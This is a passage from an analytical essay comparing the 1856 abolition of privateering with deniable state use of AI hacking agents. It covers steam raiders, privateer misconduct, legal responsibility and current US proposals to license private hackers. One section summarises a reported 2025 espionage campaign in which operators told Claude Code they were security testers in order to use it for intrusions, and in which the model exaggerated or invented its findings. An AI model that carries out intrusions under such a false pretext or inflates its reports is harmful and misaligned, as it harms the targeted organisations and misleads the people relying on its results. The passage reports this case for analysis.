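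Derby, imagining a war with France, also supposed that the French would turn their merchant ships into "vessels of war". Such ships would have been no match for a purpose-built steam warship, but they could still have attacked merchant ships.

### How far a steam privateer could go

Clarendon's phrase "however small" was the weakest part of his argument, at least against the Americans. A small steamer could carry coal for perhaps a week or two of steaming, so to raid the English Channel from New York it would have had to cross the Atlantic mostly under sail and then find coal in Europe.

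Steam privateering would have been more practical for France. Cherbourg lies about 70 miles from the Isle of Wight, so a small steamer could leave at dusk, be among British shipping by morning and return for coal the next night. Palmerston, who was prime minister in 1856, had warned the Commons in 1845 that steam had in effect built a bridge across the Channel. He was thinking of invasion, but the short crossing would have helped privateers too. They could also have taken their prizes into French ports, unless Britain blockaded those ports.

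Steam may help explain why Britain signed without the United States, a question the American explanation leaves open. If steam had made privateers from nearby ports more dangerous, a French promise not to license them was worth having by itself. No minister said this in the debate, and it would have been awkward to say about an ally. This is an inference, but it fits Clarendon's remarks about small steamers better than the prospect of an American war does.

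Large American steamers posed a more distant threat. From 1847 Congress subsidised the Collins Line, which carried mail between New York and Liverpool, on condition that the navy could convert its ships into warships. The Collins ships were the fastest liners on the Atlantic in the early 1850s and could easily have overtaken a sailing merchantman. British mail contracts also required ships that could carry guns, so officials in both countries expected fast liners to be useful in war.

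But there were very few such ships. The Collins Line had started with four and had lost two by the spring of 1856. Each had cost roughly $700,000, nearly thirty times the price of fitting out a privateer in 1812, and burned huge amounts of coal. A government might have taken that risk, but private investors would have needed an exceptional run of prizes to justify it. Ordinary American owners were still more likely to use a fast sailing ship, the kind of privateer a steam warship could most easily catch.

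Steam made short raids from nearby ports easier and long cruises by sailing ships more dangerous. A steam-powered raider was faster but depended more on ports where it could buy coal. Privateers were obsolete in 1856 only if the losses outweighed the gains, and nobody could have known at the time whether they did, because no privateer had yet fought a war against a steam navy.

### Steam raiders after the ban

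The American Civil War soon provided some evidence that raiders could still operate against steam navies. The Confederate warship *Alabama* cruised under sail to save coal and used its steam engine when it needed speed. Between 1862 and 1864 it captured about 65 merchant ships, although the Union navy grew to more than 600 vessels during the war. A single raider could still hide in a large ocean, and steam warships could not protect every merchant ship.

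The *Alabama* was a government warship, so its success does not prove that privateers could have done the same. It burned most of its captures, whereas privateers made their money by selling theirs. The *Alabama*'s career also shows how much a steam raider needed friendly harbours. From January 1862 Britain allowed ships of either side only enough coal to reach their nearest home port, and then no more from British ports for three months. In June 1864 the *Alabama* put into Cherbourg for repairs, and the Union warship *Kearsarge* waited outside and sank it when it came out.

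Governments also remained interested in armed merchant ships. In 1870, at war with France, Prussia invited shipowners to provide vessels for a volunteer force under naval command. France protested that this was privateering under another name, but the British government's lawyers thought that naval control made it different. Prussia never sent the force to sea. Later in the century, Britain and Russia arranged to use fast merchant steamers as cruisers in wartime. These governments still considered converted merchant ships useful in the age of steam, but wanted naval officers to command them.

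### What the price of the ban implies

The exchange at Paris is also evidence against the idea that privateers were already harmless, because a government that saw no danger from them would have had little reason to demand their abolition in return for its concession on neutral cargo.

Clarendon thought the concession a smaller sacrifice than Derby did, which limits the argument. But ministers could have asked for something else in return, or for nothing. They chose the ban and kept the navy's right to capture enemy merchant ships. That choice makes sense if Britain trusted its steam navy but still worried about what a few steam privateers might do to its trade.

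## What privateers' misconduct cost the states that licensed them

Lord Clarendon told the Congress of Paris that privateering was legal piracy, and neutral governments had been making similar complaints for at least a century. Privateers seized neutral ships on little evidence and sometimes robbed them. Their owners and crews kept the profits, while the government that had licensed them had to answer the protests. States may therefore have abolished privateering because the disputes it caused outweighed its usefulness to them.

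### Why crews seized doubtful ships

A British privateer's crew usually earned only a share of its prizes. French crews typically drew a wage as well, according to Steigelman, but their owners still needed captures to recover the cost of the voyage. A captain who met a neutral ship with suspicious papers had good reason to seize it, even if a court would probably release it.

Suppose a British privateer stops a Dutch ship carrying sugar worth £5,000, and its officers estimate a one-in-five chance that a court will find the sugar to be French. They gain £5,000 if they win and owe perhaps £300 in costs and damages if they lose. On average, the seizure earns them 0.2 × £5,000 − 0.8 × £300, or £760. The penalty for a wrongful seizure would have to exceed £1,250 to make the seizure unprofitable on average.

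The British government would see the same seizure differently, because four in five such seizures would do no damage to French trade and would draw a protest from the Dutch.

Governments tried to curb privateers' misconduct with bonds and prize courts, and a captain who made an unlawful capture could be personally liable for damages. But if compensation was as rare as Dr Lushington remembered from the French wars, captains had little to fear. Courts also had no prize to examine when a crew robbed a ship at sea and let it go.

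Steigelman points out that prize courts would discourage captains if they rejected too many captures, but could provoke a war with a neutral if they approved too many. Judges also faced other pressures. A judge named Bullock arrived in Jamaica in 1758 amid rumours that he had orders to condemn every Dutch ship. He promptly tried to condemn some that his predecessor had released, explaining that an officer of the Crown had a duty to increase its revenue. The following year an admiral wrote to tell him how to decide another case. Bullock read out the admiral's name in court and ruled the other way, and the lieutenant governor suspended him.

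### British privateers and neutral ships in the Seven Years' War

Bullock was condemning Dutch ships just when ministers in London were trying to calm the Dutch. In the Seven Years' War of 1756–63, Britain wanted its privateers to destroy French trade without bringing the neutral Netherlands into the war, according to The Naval Review's account of a book by the historian Anna Brinkman. This was hard because Dutch ships carried much of that trade. *‘Fire No Guns, Shed No Tears’* (2024), a study of Channel Island privateers, adds that crews were hard to control at sea and often captured neutral vessels indiscriminately.

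A 1674 treaty protected Dutch trade, and the Dutch thought the High Court of Admiralty in London was condemning their ships arbitrarily. Britain could not easily ignore their complaints, because Dutch lenders were helping to pay for its war. According to Brinkman's *Balancing Strategy* (2024), ministers encouraged the Dutch to take their cases to the Court of Prize Appeal and promised fair decisions there. That court's leading judge, Lord Hardwicke, was close to the government.

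Two appeals set the pattern for later rulings. The *Maria Theresa*'s papers were in order, but a lower court had condemned its cargo because one sailor said the goods were French. The appeal court rejected his evidence and decided for the Dutch owners. The *America* had loaded French goods at Port-au-Prince, in a colony that France closed to foreign ships in peacetime, and its captain had destroyed his papers. The court condemned the ship and cargo under what became the Rule of 1756. Brinkman (2024), in *Quelling the Crisis*, argues that Hardwicke and his colleagues designed the two cases to reassure the Dutch and to show privateers that they could still stop French colonial trade. The Dutch accepted the results and stayed neutral.

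Appeals were no remedy for plain robbery. On 11 August 1758 Nicholas Wingfield and Adams Hyde, privateersmen from Hastings on the English Channel, boarded the Danish ship *Der Reisende Jacob*, which was carrying the Danish ambassador to Spain, and stole twenty casks of butter. Historymap, a local history site, records that the Admiralty offered a reward of £500 and that accomplices turned the men in. A court convicted both of piracy in March 1759, and they were hanged.

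Parliament then changed the law. The preamble to UK Parliament's *Naval Prize Act 1758* describes "outragious Acts of Piracy and Robbery" by the crews of small vessels that were, or pretended to be, English privateers. It attributes them mostly to an earlier Act, which had obliged the Admiralty to commission any ship, however small, if the owner asked and gave security. From 1 June 1759, a ship commissioned in Europe had to be at least 100 tons, with ten guns and forty men, unless the Admiralty made an exception. A boat that could rob a passing Danish ship was cheap to fit out, while a 100-ton ship was a large investment that its owners would not want to lose.

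The Act also let the Admiralty revoke commissions, but revocation was slow. It took effect 20 days after the Admiralty notified the owners if the ship was in the Channel, three months if it was in North America or the West Indies, and six months if it was in the East Indies. Until then, the captain could go on making lawful captures unless he received notice sooner. In September 1759 the Admiralty was still advertising in The Gazette about neutral ships that privateers, or men posing as privateers, had "Piratically Robbed" during the war.

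William Pitt, the secretary of state who was directing the war, also put pressure on individual captors. In June 1757 a British privateer took the *San Juan Batista*, a Spanish ship carrying French East India goods. The Spanish said a Spaniard had bought the goods in Spain, while the captors said the cargo had come straight from a French ship. Pitt pressed the privateer's owners until they gave up the ship and the cargo.

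These efforts worked better with the northern neutrals than with Spain. The French had hoped to bring the Danes and the Dutch into a league against British searches, but had essentially given up by the spring of 1759. American Foreign Relations' *Armed Neutralities* says they failed mainly because the neutrals depended on British goodwill for their overseas trade. Spain did go to war, and *The Uneasy Neutrality* (McLachlan, online 2011) calls the dispute over captured Spanish ships "undoubtedly one of the chief causes". Spain had other grievances, including British settlements in Honduras and exclusion from the Newfoundland fishery, and its new king favoured France. The captures worsened a quarrel that might have led to war without them.

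### Latin American privateers from Baltimore

Between 1816 and 1822 the United States had to deal with privateers it had not licensed. Spain's American colonies were fighting for independence and had few ships. Early in 1816 Thomas Taylor, an American citizen who had sailed as a privateer from Buenos Aires, arrived in Baltimore with six letters of marque from that city. He bought two former privateers left over from the War of 1812 and ordered a third ship. More than a hundred further commissions followed. Baltimore had investors, fast ships and experienced crews with little to do in peacetime.

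The United States was at peace with Spain and Portugal, whose ships these privateers attacked. A 1794 law already made it a crime to fit out a ship in an American port to attack a friendly country. Luis de Onís, the Spanish minister, sent at least seven letters on the subject between January and March 1817. José Correa da Serra, the Portuguese minister, pressed for stronger laws, and Congress passed new neutrality acts in March 1817 and April 1818.

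Officials did little with the new powers. According to *Plaintiffs v. Privateers* (2012), the customs collector in Boston told his colleague in Providence that he did not take the bonds that the 1817 act allowed him to demand from suspicious ships. Prosecutors tried Taylor for piracy but failed to convict him, and a New York newspaper accused the judges of dining with him during the trial. John Quincy Adams, then secretary of state, suspected corruption among the Baltimore officials.

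So when a captured cargo turned up in an American port, the local Spanish or Portuguese consul sued in federal court to have it returned to its original owners. The court would not normally question a capture made under a foreign government's commission, so the consul had to prove that the privateer had armed or recruited illegally in the United States. In January 1817 Juan Stoughton, the Spanish consul in Boston, wrote to thank his colleague in Baltimore for information about the privateer *Mangore*. The Baltimore consul had also hired a lawyer to represent Stoughton while members of the ship's crew gave evidence.

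Some of these suits were over small amounts of property, such as Stoughton's for 280 Spanish dollars, 42 pipes (large casks) of rum and three boxes of cigars. By Onís's account, the richest captures were worth about a million dollars each. At least nine cases reached the Supreme Court between 1819 and 1825. In 1822, in the *Santissima Trinidad*, the court ordered the return of a cargo that included 89 bales of cochineal, a valuable red dye, because the ship that took it had illegally enlarged its crew in Baltimore. The court also said that Americans could lawfully send an armed ship abroad for sale, so a careful builder could still supply a privateer.

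The lawsuits returned some property but could not recover goods that never came into an American port. In September 1820 Adams rejected Correa's request that the United States compensate the Portuguese owners. The episode brought the government several years of diplomatic trouble and led to two new laws, but the government paid no damages. The governments that had issued the commissions suffered even less from these complaints. Spain regarded them as rebels and could hardly ask them for compensation without treating them as states, so it complained to Washington instead.

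### The *Alabama* award

Half a century later, the United States made the same kind of complaint against Britain. Britain's printed case to the arbitrators in 1872 included Onís's letters from 1817, which showed how badly the Americans had policed their own harbours.

The dispute concerned Confederate ships that British yards had built during the American Civil War. The American minister in London warned the British government about the *Alabama*'s purpose, but the ship left the Mersey without guns in July 1862 and took its weapons aboard off the Azores. British ministers later argued that they were not responsible because the ships had armed outside British waters. In the extract that Trans-Lex reproduces, the United States complained that Britain had failed to use "due diligence" by letting such ships leave, not seizing them when they returned to British ports, and allowing Confederate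 warships undue favours there.

In an 1871 treaty, Britain agreed that the arbitrators could judge its conduct by a rule of due diligence, although it denied that this rule had been part of international law during the war. On 14 September 1872 the arbitrators ordered Britain to pay $15.5 million for the damage done by the *Alabama*, the *Florida* and, for part of its cruise, the *Shenandoah*. The British government paid this rather than the shipbuilders, as Steven Wills notes in an article for the Center for Maritime Strategy.

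The ships were Confederate warships under naval officers, not privateers, although Wills uses the award to warn any state that might want to revive privateering. The Confederacy, which had commissioned them, ceased to exist in 1865, and Britain paid as the host state, where the ships had been built. The award came 16 years after the Declaration of Paris, so it cannot have influenced the ban. It shows that after the ban a state could still face a large bill for raiders it had neither licensed nor sent out.

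The United States and Britain both responded by tightening the rules for their own ports and shipyards. Congress did so in 1817 and 1818. In 1870 Britain passed a new Foreign Enlistment Act, which made it an offence to build a ship knowing that a foreign state would use it against a friendly country.

### Thomson's argument about responsibility

The political scientist Janice Thomson sees cases like these as part of a much larger change. *A Few More Sovereignties* (2005), Laboratorium's review of her book, summarises her starting point: for six centuries, until about 1900, states shared the legitimate use of force across borders with mercenaries, privateers, trading companies with their own armies and private invaders of foreign countries.

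Thomson argues in *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns* (1994) that rulers tolerated private violence because it was cheap and they could deny responsibility for it. A ruler could take a share of the gains from a private expedition if it succeeded, or call it a private affair if it caused a quarrel. But private forces also attacked the wrong targets, drew their home states into unwanted conflicts and sometimes turned to piracy when a war ended. Other governments stopped accepting the excuse and began to hold each state responsible for violence that came from its territory, which gave states a strong reason to control or suppress it.

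The Baltimore and *Alabama* cases fit this argument well. The American government could say truthfully that Buenos Aires had commissioned the privateers, and Britain could say that the Confederacy had commissioned the *Alabama*. Neither answer satisfied the countries that had lost ships. The United States could refuse to pay in 1820, but Britain could not by 1872, which suggests that the standard had become stricter.

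Licensed privateering fits Thomson's argument less well, because a letter of marque left little room for denial. When a British privateer took a Dutch ship, Britain could not call it a private affair, since the captain carried a British commission and a British court ruled on the capture. State responsibility for privateers was therefore not new in 1856. Britain had accepted much of it in the 1750s, when it changed its licensing law and used its appeal court to settle Dutch complaints. The argument explains why governments wanted more control over private violence, but not why they banned privateers after regulating them for so long.

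### Why the ban did not come a century earlier

Misconduct by privateers was notorious by the 1750s, and the Seven Years' War showed how much trouble they caused. Yet Britain licensed far more of them in the American War of Independence. Ministers evidently thought that tighter rules had made the problem tolerable, or that the damage to enemy trade outweighed it. This suggests that the trouble privateers caused was not enough to bring about abolition.

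This motive also fails to predict which countries joined the treaty. Spain had lost ships to British privateers in the 1750s and to Baltimore privateers after 1816, yet it refused to give up privateering until 1908. The United States had spent years dealing with the Baltimore lawsuits and also refused. Portugal, whose merchants had suffered alongside the Spanish, did join. Spain and the United States cared more about keeping a weapon they might need against a stronger navy than about what they had suffered from other people's privateers.

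There was no recent scandal over privateering in 1856 either. None of the belligerents in the Crimean War had licensed privateers, and the worst of the Latin American privateering had ended about thirty years earlier.

The treaty's cargo rules would have removed one of the main causes of trouble. Many disputes with neutrals arose because privateers claimed that goods on a neutral ship secretly belonged to the enemy. Once the neutral flag protected enemy goods, a captor gained nothing by proving this. Privateers could still have made false claims about contraband or blockade, and might have made more of them with fewer lawful prizes available. But a government that cared only about complaints from neutrals could have accepted the new cargo rules and waited to see whether privateers still caused trouble.

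Misconduct helps explain the temporary decision in 1854 to license no privateers. Crawford writes that Britain wanted to assure the Americans that privateers would not board their merchant ships, and hoped in return to keep Russian privateers out of American ports. A privateer crew searching American cargoes for a share of the proceeds could have caused the quarrel that Clarendon feared. France had made a similar choice in 1823, announcing that it would license no privateers in its war with Spain. Governments could avoid the problem in a particular war without a treaty, by issuing no commissions.

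A permanent ban protected a country from other states' privateers, which its own restraint could not do. Enemy privateers would have been a danger even if they had all followed the rules, since a well-behaved French privateer could still capture a British merchant ship. Clarendon's case for the ban rested largely on that danger. Privateers' bad reputation also left them with few defenders. Even the peers who thought Britain had given up too much for the ban did not want to keep privateering.

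### The humanitarian case and Marcy's reply

Part of this reputation came from critics who objected to privateering even when it was lawful. During the American War of Independence, the Quakers disciplined members who went privateering or bought captured goods, which they regarded as stolen. William Rotch, a Quaker whaling merchant from Nantucket, described the hunger that New England privateers had caused among families in Nova Scotia. William Whipple, a member of the Continental Congress, objected because he thought privateering taught Americans vice and greed.

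Benjamin Franklin combined several of these arguments in a 1782 essay. He wrote that the hope of plunder gave people a reason to want war, and that privateering ruined innocent traders. A country also lost the labour of men who went to sea as privateers, and some of them became robbers when peace put them out of work. In a 1780 letter, he had proposed that armies and navies leave farmers, fishermen and unarmed traders alone, and pay a fair price for anything they had to take. Franklin had himself commissioned privateers as minister to France, so he evidently did not think his own country should stop first.

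After the War of 1812, religious reformers founded peace societies in New York, Massachusetts and Ohio. Congress considered four of their petitions against privateering in the winter of 1819–20, when the Baltimore privateers were doing particular harm to its reputation, but did not abolish the practice. The Plainfield Peace Society in Massachusetts argued that privateers trained young men in violence, and that nobody should be surprised if those men kept robbing ships after the war.

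In 1856 William Marcy answered the charge that privateers were greedy by saying that naval crews took prize money too. The Seven Years' War supports his point, since the Royal Navy's HMS *Squirrel* captured the *America*, one of the two Dutch ships at the centre of the dispute over neutral rights. Merchants lost the same amount whether a privateer or a naval ship took their goods.

The Massachusetts Peace Society saw this difficulty long before Marcy did. In its 1820 petition, the society conceded that consistency required protecting merchants from warships as well, but it asked for an end to privateering first because it considered privateering the greater evil. It also suggested that governments stop paying prize money to naval crews.

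Marcy's reply succeeds as an argument about the treatment of merchants, because governments concerned mainly about innocent traders would have accepted his amendment and protected them from navies as well.

His reply is less convincing as an argument about control. The Admiralty could order a salaried naval captain to leave neutral ships alone without depriving him of his living. After Congress abolished prize money for the US Navy in 1899 and set naval pay at roughly the army's level, the navy could still capture merchant ships. Privateering could not be reformed this way because its owners and crews depended on prizes for their income.

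## What deniable AI agents are, and how they differ from licensed privateers

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that pursues a goal through many steps, using other software as tools and choosing most of the steps itself. Neutral governments knew whom to blame for a privateer because its captain carried a commission from the state that had licensed him, but a deniable AI agent has no such document linking it to the state that uses it. The known examples come from hacking, where agents look for weaknesses in foreign computers, break in and copy data.

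### Who gives the agent its orders

In the simplest case, a state's intelligence service runs the agent directly and hides only the state's identity, for instance by renting servers in the name of an invented company.

A state can also rely on a contractor or a criminal group. *Pirates of the Cyber Seas* (Dwan, Paige and McLaughlin, 2022) describes relationships that range from close control, through indirect help, to repeatedly ignoring attacks on foreigners. Human hackers provide well-documented examples. In 1986 a group of West Germans searched American government computers and sold what they copied to the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service. In July 2020 American prosecutors charged two former engineering students with hacking companies both for their own profit and for China's Ministry of State Security.

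An agent may also act under nobody's command. Suppose an operator loses control of an agent, and it keeps stealing from foreign companies. Officials in the country that hosts its servers find out, but leave it running because it harms only their rivals. This case is hypothetical, and the nearest precedent, the Morris Worm of 1988, served no state. The worm was a program that copied itself across the early internet much faster than the student who wrote it had intended.

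### The espionage campaign of September 2025

The most detailed public account of AI agents working for a state is *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic found that a group it described as Chinese and state-sponsored was using Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to break into computers. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Over the next ten days, it closed the group's accounts and warned the affected organisations.

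Anthropic estimated that the agents did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, based on the speed and volume of requests. People chose the targets and decided when to move from searching to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords, and which data to take. In one example, the agents worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic was judging the models of autumn 2025, and later ones may need less checking.

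The operators had told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing their clients' defences, so even a complete record of the agents' instructions would have shown a false employer.

Anthropic did not publish its evidence for the link to China, or say whether the group belonged to an intelligence service or was a contractor. It may have had good reasons, since publishing such evidence can teach attackers what to hide. But the case is much stronger evidence of what the agents did than of who ordered it. Anthropic could see the campaign only because the group used its commercial service. If the group had run a freely downloadable model on its own machines, no AI company would have had a record of the work.

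### Later cases of misuse

Anthropic has since tracked many more cases of misuse. Malpedia's index entry *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) lists 37 group labels for the company's September 2026 report on misuse. The labels do not show how many of these groups had links to a state, so readers can infer little about deniable operations from the number.

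Even a company that detects misuse may not learn who is behind it. An attacker could buy access to a commercial model from another customer, and the company's records would then lead to that customer instead of the attacker.

Because agents make mistakes, governments also have a new excuse. A government whose agent damaged a foreign hospital could say the agent had exceeded its instructions, and outsiders would struggle to disprove it.

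### When a state is responsible

That excuse would probably fail in law if the government's own service had been running the agent. Under the 2001 articles on state responsibility by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, a state is responsible for what its services do in their official capacity, even when they exceed their orders. The articles do not mention AI, but a service that uses an agent is still the one acting. Working under cover makes the state's responsibility harder to prove but does not reduce it.

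A state is usually responsible for what contractors or criminals do only if the victim can show that they acted on its instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice applied a strict version of this test in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States, which had armed, trained and financed the Contra rebels. The court held the United States responsible for that support but not for the rebels' abuses, because Nicaragua had not shown that the Americans had effective control of the operations in which the abuses occurred. By the same reasoning, a government that gave a criminal group a powerful AI model but let the group choose its victims might not be responsible for the attacks themselves.

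A state that merely tolerates attacks can still break a different rule, which forbids states from knowingly letting others use their territory to violate another state's rights. The same court applied this rule in 1949, when it held Albania responsible for mines in its waters that had damaged two British warships. The court did not decide who had laid the mines, but it found that Albania must have known about them and had failed to warn the ships. The American complaint about the *Alabama* was similar. This rule is the most likely to cover an agent that nobody commands, but the victim would have to show that the host government knew about the agent and could have stopped it.

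Such knowledge is hard to prove. Egloff (2015), in *Cybersecurity and the Age of Privateering*, discusses the 2007 attacks on Estonia, which came partly from Russian internet addresses. Russia did not give Estonia the legal assistance provided for in a treaty between them, and Egloff takes this as a sign of tacit support. That inference is reasonable, but a government might also refuse to help because of a political quarrel, or to avoid exposing its officials to foreign investigators.

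UN groups of government experts said in 2013 and 2015 that states must not use proxies to commit internationally wrongful acts through computer networks, and should try to prevent others from using their territory for such acts. The 2015 group added that an attack's apparent origin in a country may not be enough to blame its government, and that states should substantiate their accusations. The groups' reports are not treaties and created no court or penalty.

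Their wording also leaves gaps. The ban covers only internationally wrongful acts, and international law has no general prohibition on spying, so a campaign like the one Anthropic described might not violate the ban. Dwan and colleagues complain that neither panel defined a proxy precisely. The broad description they quote covers "individuals, groups, or organisations", including criminal ones. It would cover people running an agent for a state, but not an agent with no operator.

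### American plans to license private operators

These norms discourage states from using proxies, but some American politicians want to license private hackers openly. Representative David Schweikert's bill for cyber letters of marque has been in committee since August 2025, according to an Aspen Digital article by Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official. Another bill, which Senator Mike Lee introduced on 18 December 2025, would let the president issue letters of marque against cartel members.

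Wavell Room's *Licensed to Hack* describes Lee's bill and argues that Britain should adopt a similar system. It says that private hackers already operate, and that Russia, China and Iran use them without accepting responsibility. A democracy could instead license them, with courts to review their work and criminal penalties for exceeding their authority. The article argues for openness as much as for hacking, but one country's licences would not make its rivals acknowledge their own proxies.

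Senator Roger Wicker's proposal would let the Pentagon hire a company "for the sole purpose of access generation and maintenance", which means breaking into computers and keeping a way back in. The proposal is Section 1604 of the annual defence bill, which Wicker reported from the Senate Armed Services Committee on 15 June 2026 (GovInfo, *S. 4784 (RS)*, 2026). It does not use the term "letter of marque". Contractors can already supply hacking tools, but only uniformed personnel may use them against an adversary, according to an event notice from the Institute for Security and Technology (*Contractors at the Keyboard?*, 2026).

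Karpf's *Section 1604* sets out the conditions. The company would use its own equipment under the authority of US Cyber Command, with a cleared government employee or member of the armed forces present at all times. The Pentagon would have to report to the congressional defence committees within 48 hours of the start of each operation, and again at its end. Each report would name the target, the contractor and the supervising official. The authority would expire at the end of 2030. On 14 July a vote to advance the bill towards debate failed, although 50 senators supported it and 46 opposed it. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) lists a new motion to take it up on 27 July.

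Supporters of contractor cyber operations say Cyber Command has too few people. Breaking Defense's *SASC advances provision to allow contractor cyber operations* (2026) cites an estimate that China has ten times as many cyber personnel as the United States. Getting into a target can take months or years, and someone then has to maintain access as the owner fixes weaknesses. Contractors could do that work while military staff concentrated on attacks. Karpf adds that Section 1604 would require more records than current practice. Microsoft, for example, had no duty to report to Congress when it used a court order in June 2026 to disable more than 200 internet addresses used by criminals.

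Critics object that only the state should use force, and that limiting companies to "access" restrains them very little. In the SolarWinds campaign, Russian hackers stayed inside about a dozen American federal agencies for months and did little beyond gaining and keeping access. Gary Brown, formerly Cyber Command's senior lawyer, told Breaking Defense that contractors using their own equipment could become legitimate military targets. He also feared that the practice would weaken the norms that protect civilian infrastructure.

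Kurt Sanger, another former Cyber Command lawyer, thought such access was closer to a minor trespass than to a burglary. Herbert Lin of Stanford compared it to North Korea digging a tunnel under the border without sending troops through it. Lin's comparison is better, because the owner of a hacked network cannot know whether the intruder plans to go further.

President Trump set up a related programme without waiting for Congress. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a memorandum of 12 August, lets vetted American companies spy on foreign criminal groups and disrupt their computers. Two officials, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, must review each operation, and the company needs written approval before it acts. The officials cannot approve an operation likely to kill or seriously injure anyone or amount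 to a use of force under international law. The departments may require each company to post a bond of at least $1 million, which it would lose if it broke its contract.

Lynch thinks the bond shows that the programme is a form of licensing, because governments command their own agents but demand bonds from people they license, as Congress did with privateers. The comparison goes too far, because the companies need approval for each operation, while privateers did not need permission for each capture. His criticism of the supervision is more persuasive. If an operation hits an American computer by mistake, the company has to notice, stop and report itself. The memorandum does not mention AI agents, but using them would make this problem worse. The agents in the 2025 campaign made several requests a second at their busiest, too many for an official to review individually after approving an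 operation.

The memorandum also sets an unusual rule for attribution, treating a foreign hacking group as criminal unless clear intelligence shows that it is part of a foreign government or works wholly under its direction. A gang that robs companies for itself but sometimes takes orders from an intelligence service would therefore remain a permitted target. Orrick's *White House releases cybercrime executive order and strategy document* (2026) reports that the president's order of 6 March acknowledged that criminal groups behind ransomware and fraud often have foreign state support. The rule lets the United States attack such a group without accusing its sponsor, so the sponsor's deniability is useful to both governments.

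An article on Lawfare had earlier warned that other countries would claim the same right to license hackers against American companies. It quotes Lord Palmerston, who argued that privateering did most harm to the country with the most merchant ships and was least useful to the one with the largest navy. The article accepts that the United States is less dominant online than Britain was at sea. But American companies have much to lose, so the warning about reprisals still applies.

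### Why privateers wanted papers

Several writers have called state-backed hackers modern privateers. Dwan and colleagues note that both work for a state without joining its forces, prefer poorly defended targets and often make a profit. But they reject "privateer" as a legal label for hackers, because states have abolished privateering and no modern commission gives a private hacker the protection a privateer's commission gave. A civilian who takes a direct part in a war by hacking becomes a lawful target while doing so, and cannot claim prisoner-of-war status if captured.

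That protection was one reason privateersmen wanted written proof of their connection to the state. In 1582 the captors of a French raiding party executed almost 400 men who could not produce a commission, although they were evidently fighting for the French Crown. A privateer also needed a commission to sell its prizes lawfully.

The people behind an AI agent have neither of the privateer's reasons to want a public commission. They do not need its protection from hanging, because the agent cannot be hanged and they can stay at home. Stolen information can be used without a prize court's approval, and it is often most useful while its owner does not know it was taken. A letter of marque would only help the victim identify who was responsible.

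Dwan and colleagues suggest that captured hackers could escape personal liability by revealing their sponsor, as privateers did. This is doubtful, since the sponsor could disown them. In the 2020 case, American prosecutors alleged that the two men were linked to a Chinese ministry but still charged them.

The contrast is weaker for earlier centuries. Ford (2010), in *Here Come the Cyber-Privateers*, writes that Francis Drake and John Hawkins raided Spanish ships while Elizabeth I pretended they acted on their own. The queen invested in some of their voyages and took a share of the profits, but everyone understood that she would disown them if Spain caught them. When Drake prepared to attack Cadiz, she sent an order forbidding it, but it arrived after he had sailed. Deniable AI agents resemble these raiders more than the licensed privateers that the powers banned in 1856.

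Even so, the Spanish knew who Drake was and which country he came from. Egloff points out that identifying a ship meant checking whether the crew matched the flag, the flag matched the papers and the papers were genuine. After a computer attack, investigators first have to link it to a group, often by the tools and techniques that group usually uses, and then link the group to a government, which is much harder. AI agents could make even the first step harder. The group in the 2025 campaign relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools, and if many groups use the same model and tools, their attacks may look alike.

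The American programme falls between licensed privateering and deniable hacking. The government has announced the programme, but the memorandum defines its surveillance operations as ones meant to remain undetected.

| | Licensed privateer | Company in the American programme | Deniable AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| State's authorisation | commission carried on board | written approval for each operation | secret or absent |
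| What the victim can learn | which government licensed the ship | perhaps nothing | perhaps only a suspected sponsor |
| Who reviews the action | prize court, after the capture | federal officials, before the operation | the sponsor, if anyone |
| Financial security | bond | bond, if the departments require one | none that a victim can claim |

Secrecy also limits how a state can respond when an agent harms the wrong victim. Britain could settle Dutch complaints about privateers in its own courts because it had never denied licensing them. A government using a deniable agent can secretly shut the agent down or punish its operators, but it cannot offer the victim a hearing or openly pay compensation without admitting that the agent worked for it.

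## Which of the 1856 motives would lead states to renounce deniable AI agents

Privateers drew complaints against the states that licensed them. A government that can disown its AI agents avoids most such complaints, so it has less reason to give the agents up. But it also suffers from other states' agents, and might accept a ban to be rid of them.

### A condition for joining

The following condition is an illustration with invented numbers. A state joins a ban if

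pL + C > V + K

Here L is the harm that other states' agents do to a state, and p is the share of that harm the ban would remove. C is the value of anything the other members give the state for joining. V is the value of its own agents, minus any harm they do to it, and K is its loss from whatever it concedes to the other members.

A state like Britain in 1856 has a huge merchant fleet and loses 100 to enemy privateers. The ban would remove four fifths of that loss, a gain of 80, which is all the state gets from the treaty. In return, it gives up its own privateers, which are worth only 20 because few of its merchants still want to send them out, and loses another 40 through its concession on neutral cargo. It joins because the gain exceeds the total loss of 60.

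A state like the United States of 1856 faces an enemy that relies on its navy, so it loses only 30 to enemy privateers, while its own privateers are worth 60 to it. It concedes nothing, and the treaty's cargo rules are worth 20 to it. By joining, it would gain 44 and give up 60, so it refuses. Even a perfect ban would raise its gain only to 50. If the other members increased their offer from 20 to 40, it would gain 64 and join. The Marcy amendment, which would have protected merchant ships from navies as well, was an attempt to get a better offer of this kind. But the Britain-like state had only 20 to spare, so it would reject any amendment that made it lose more than that.

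| State | p | L | C | V | K | Gain | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain-like | 0.8 | 100 | 0 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 60 | joins |
| America-like | 0.8 | 30 | 20 | 60 | 0 | 44 | 60 | refuses |
| America-like, better offer | 0.8 | 30 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 64 | 60 | joins |
| Britain-like, deniable agents | 0.2 | 100 | 0 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 60 | refuses |
| America-like, better offer, deniable agents | 0.2 | 30 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 46 | 60 | refuses |

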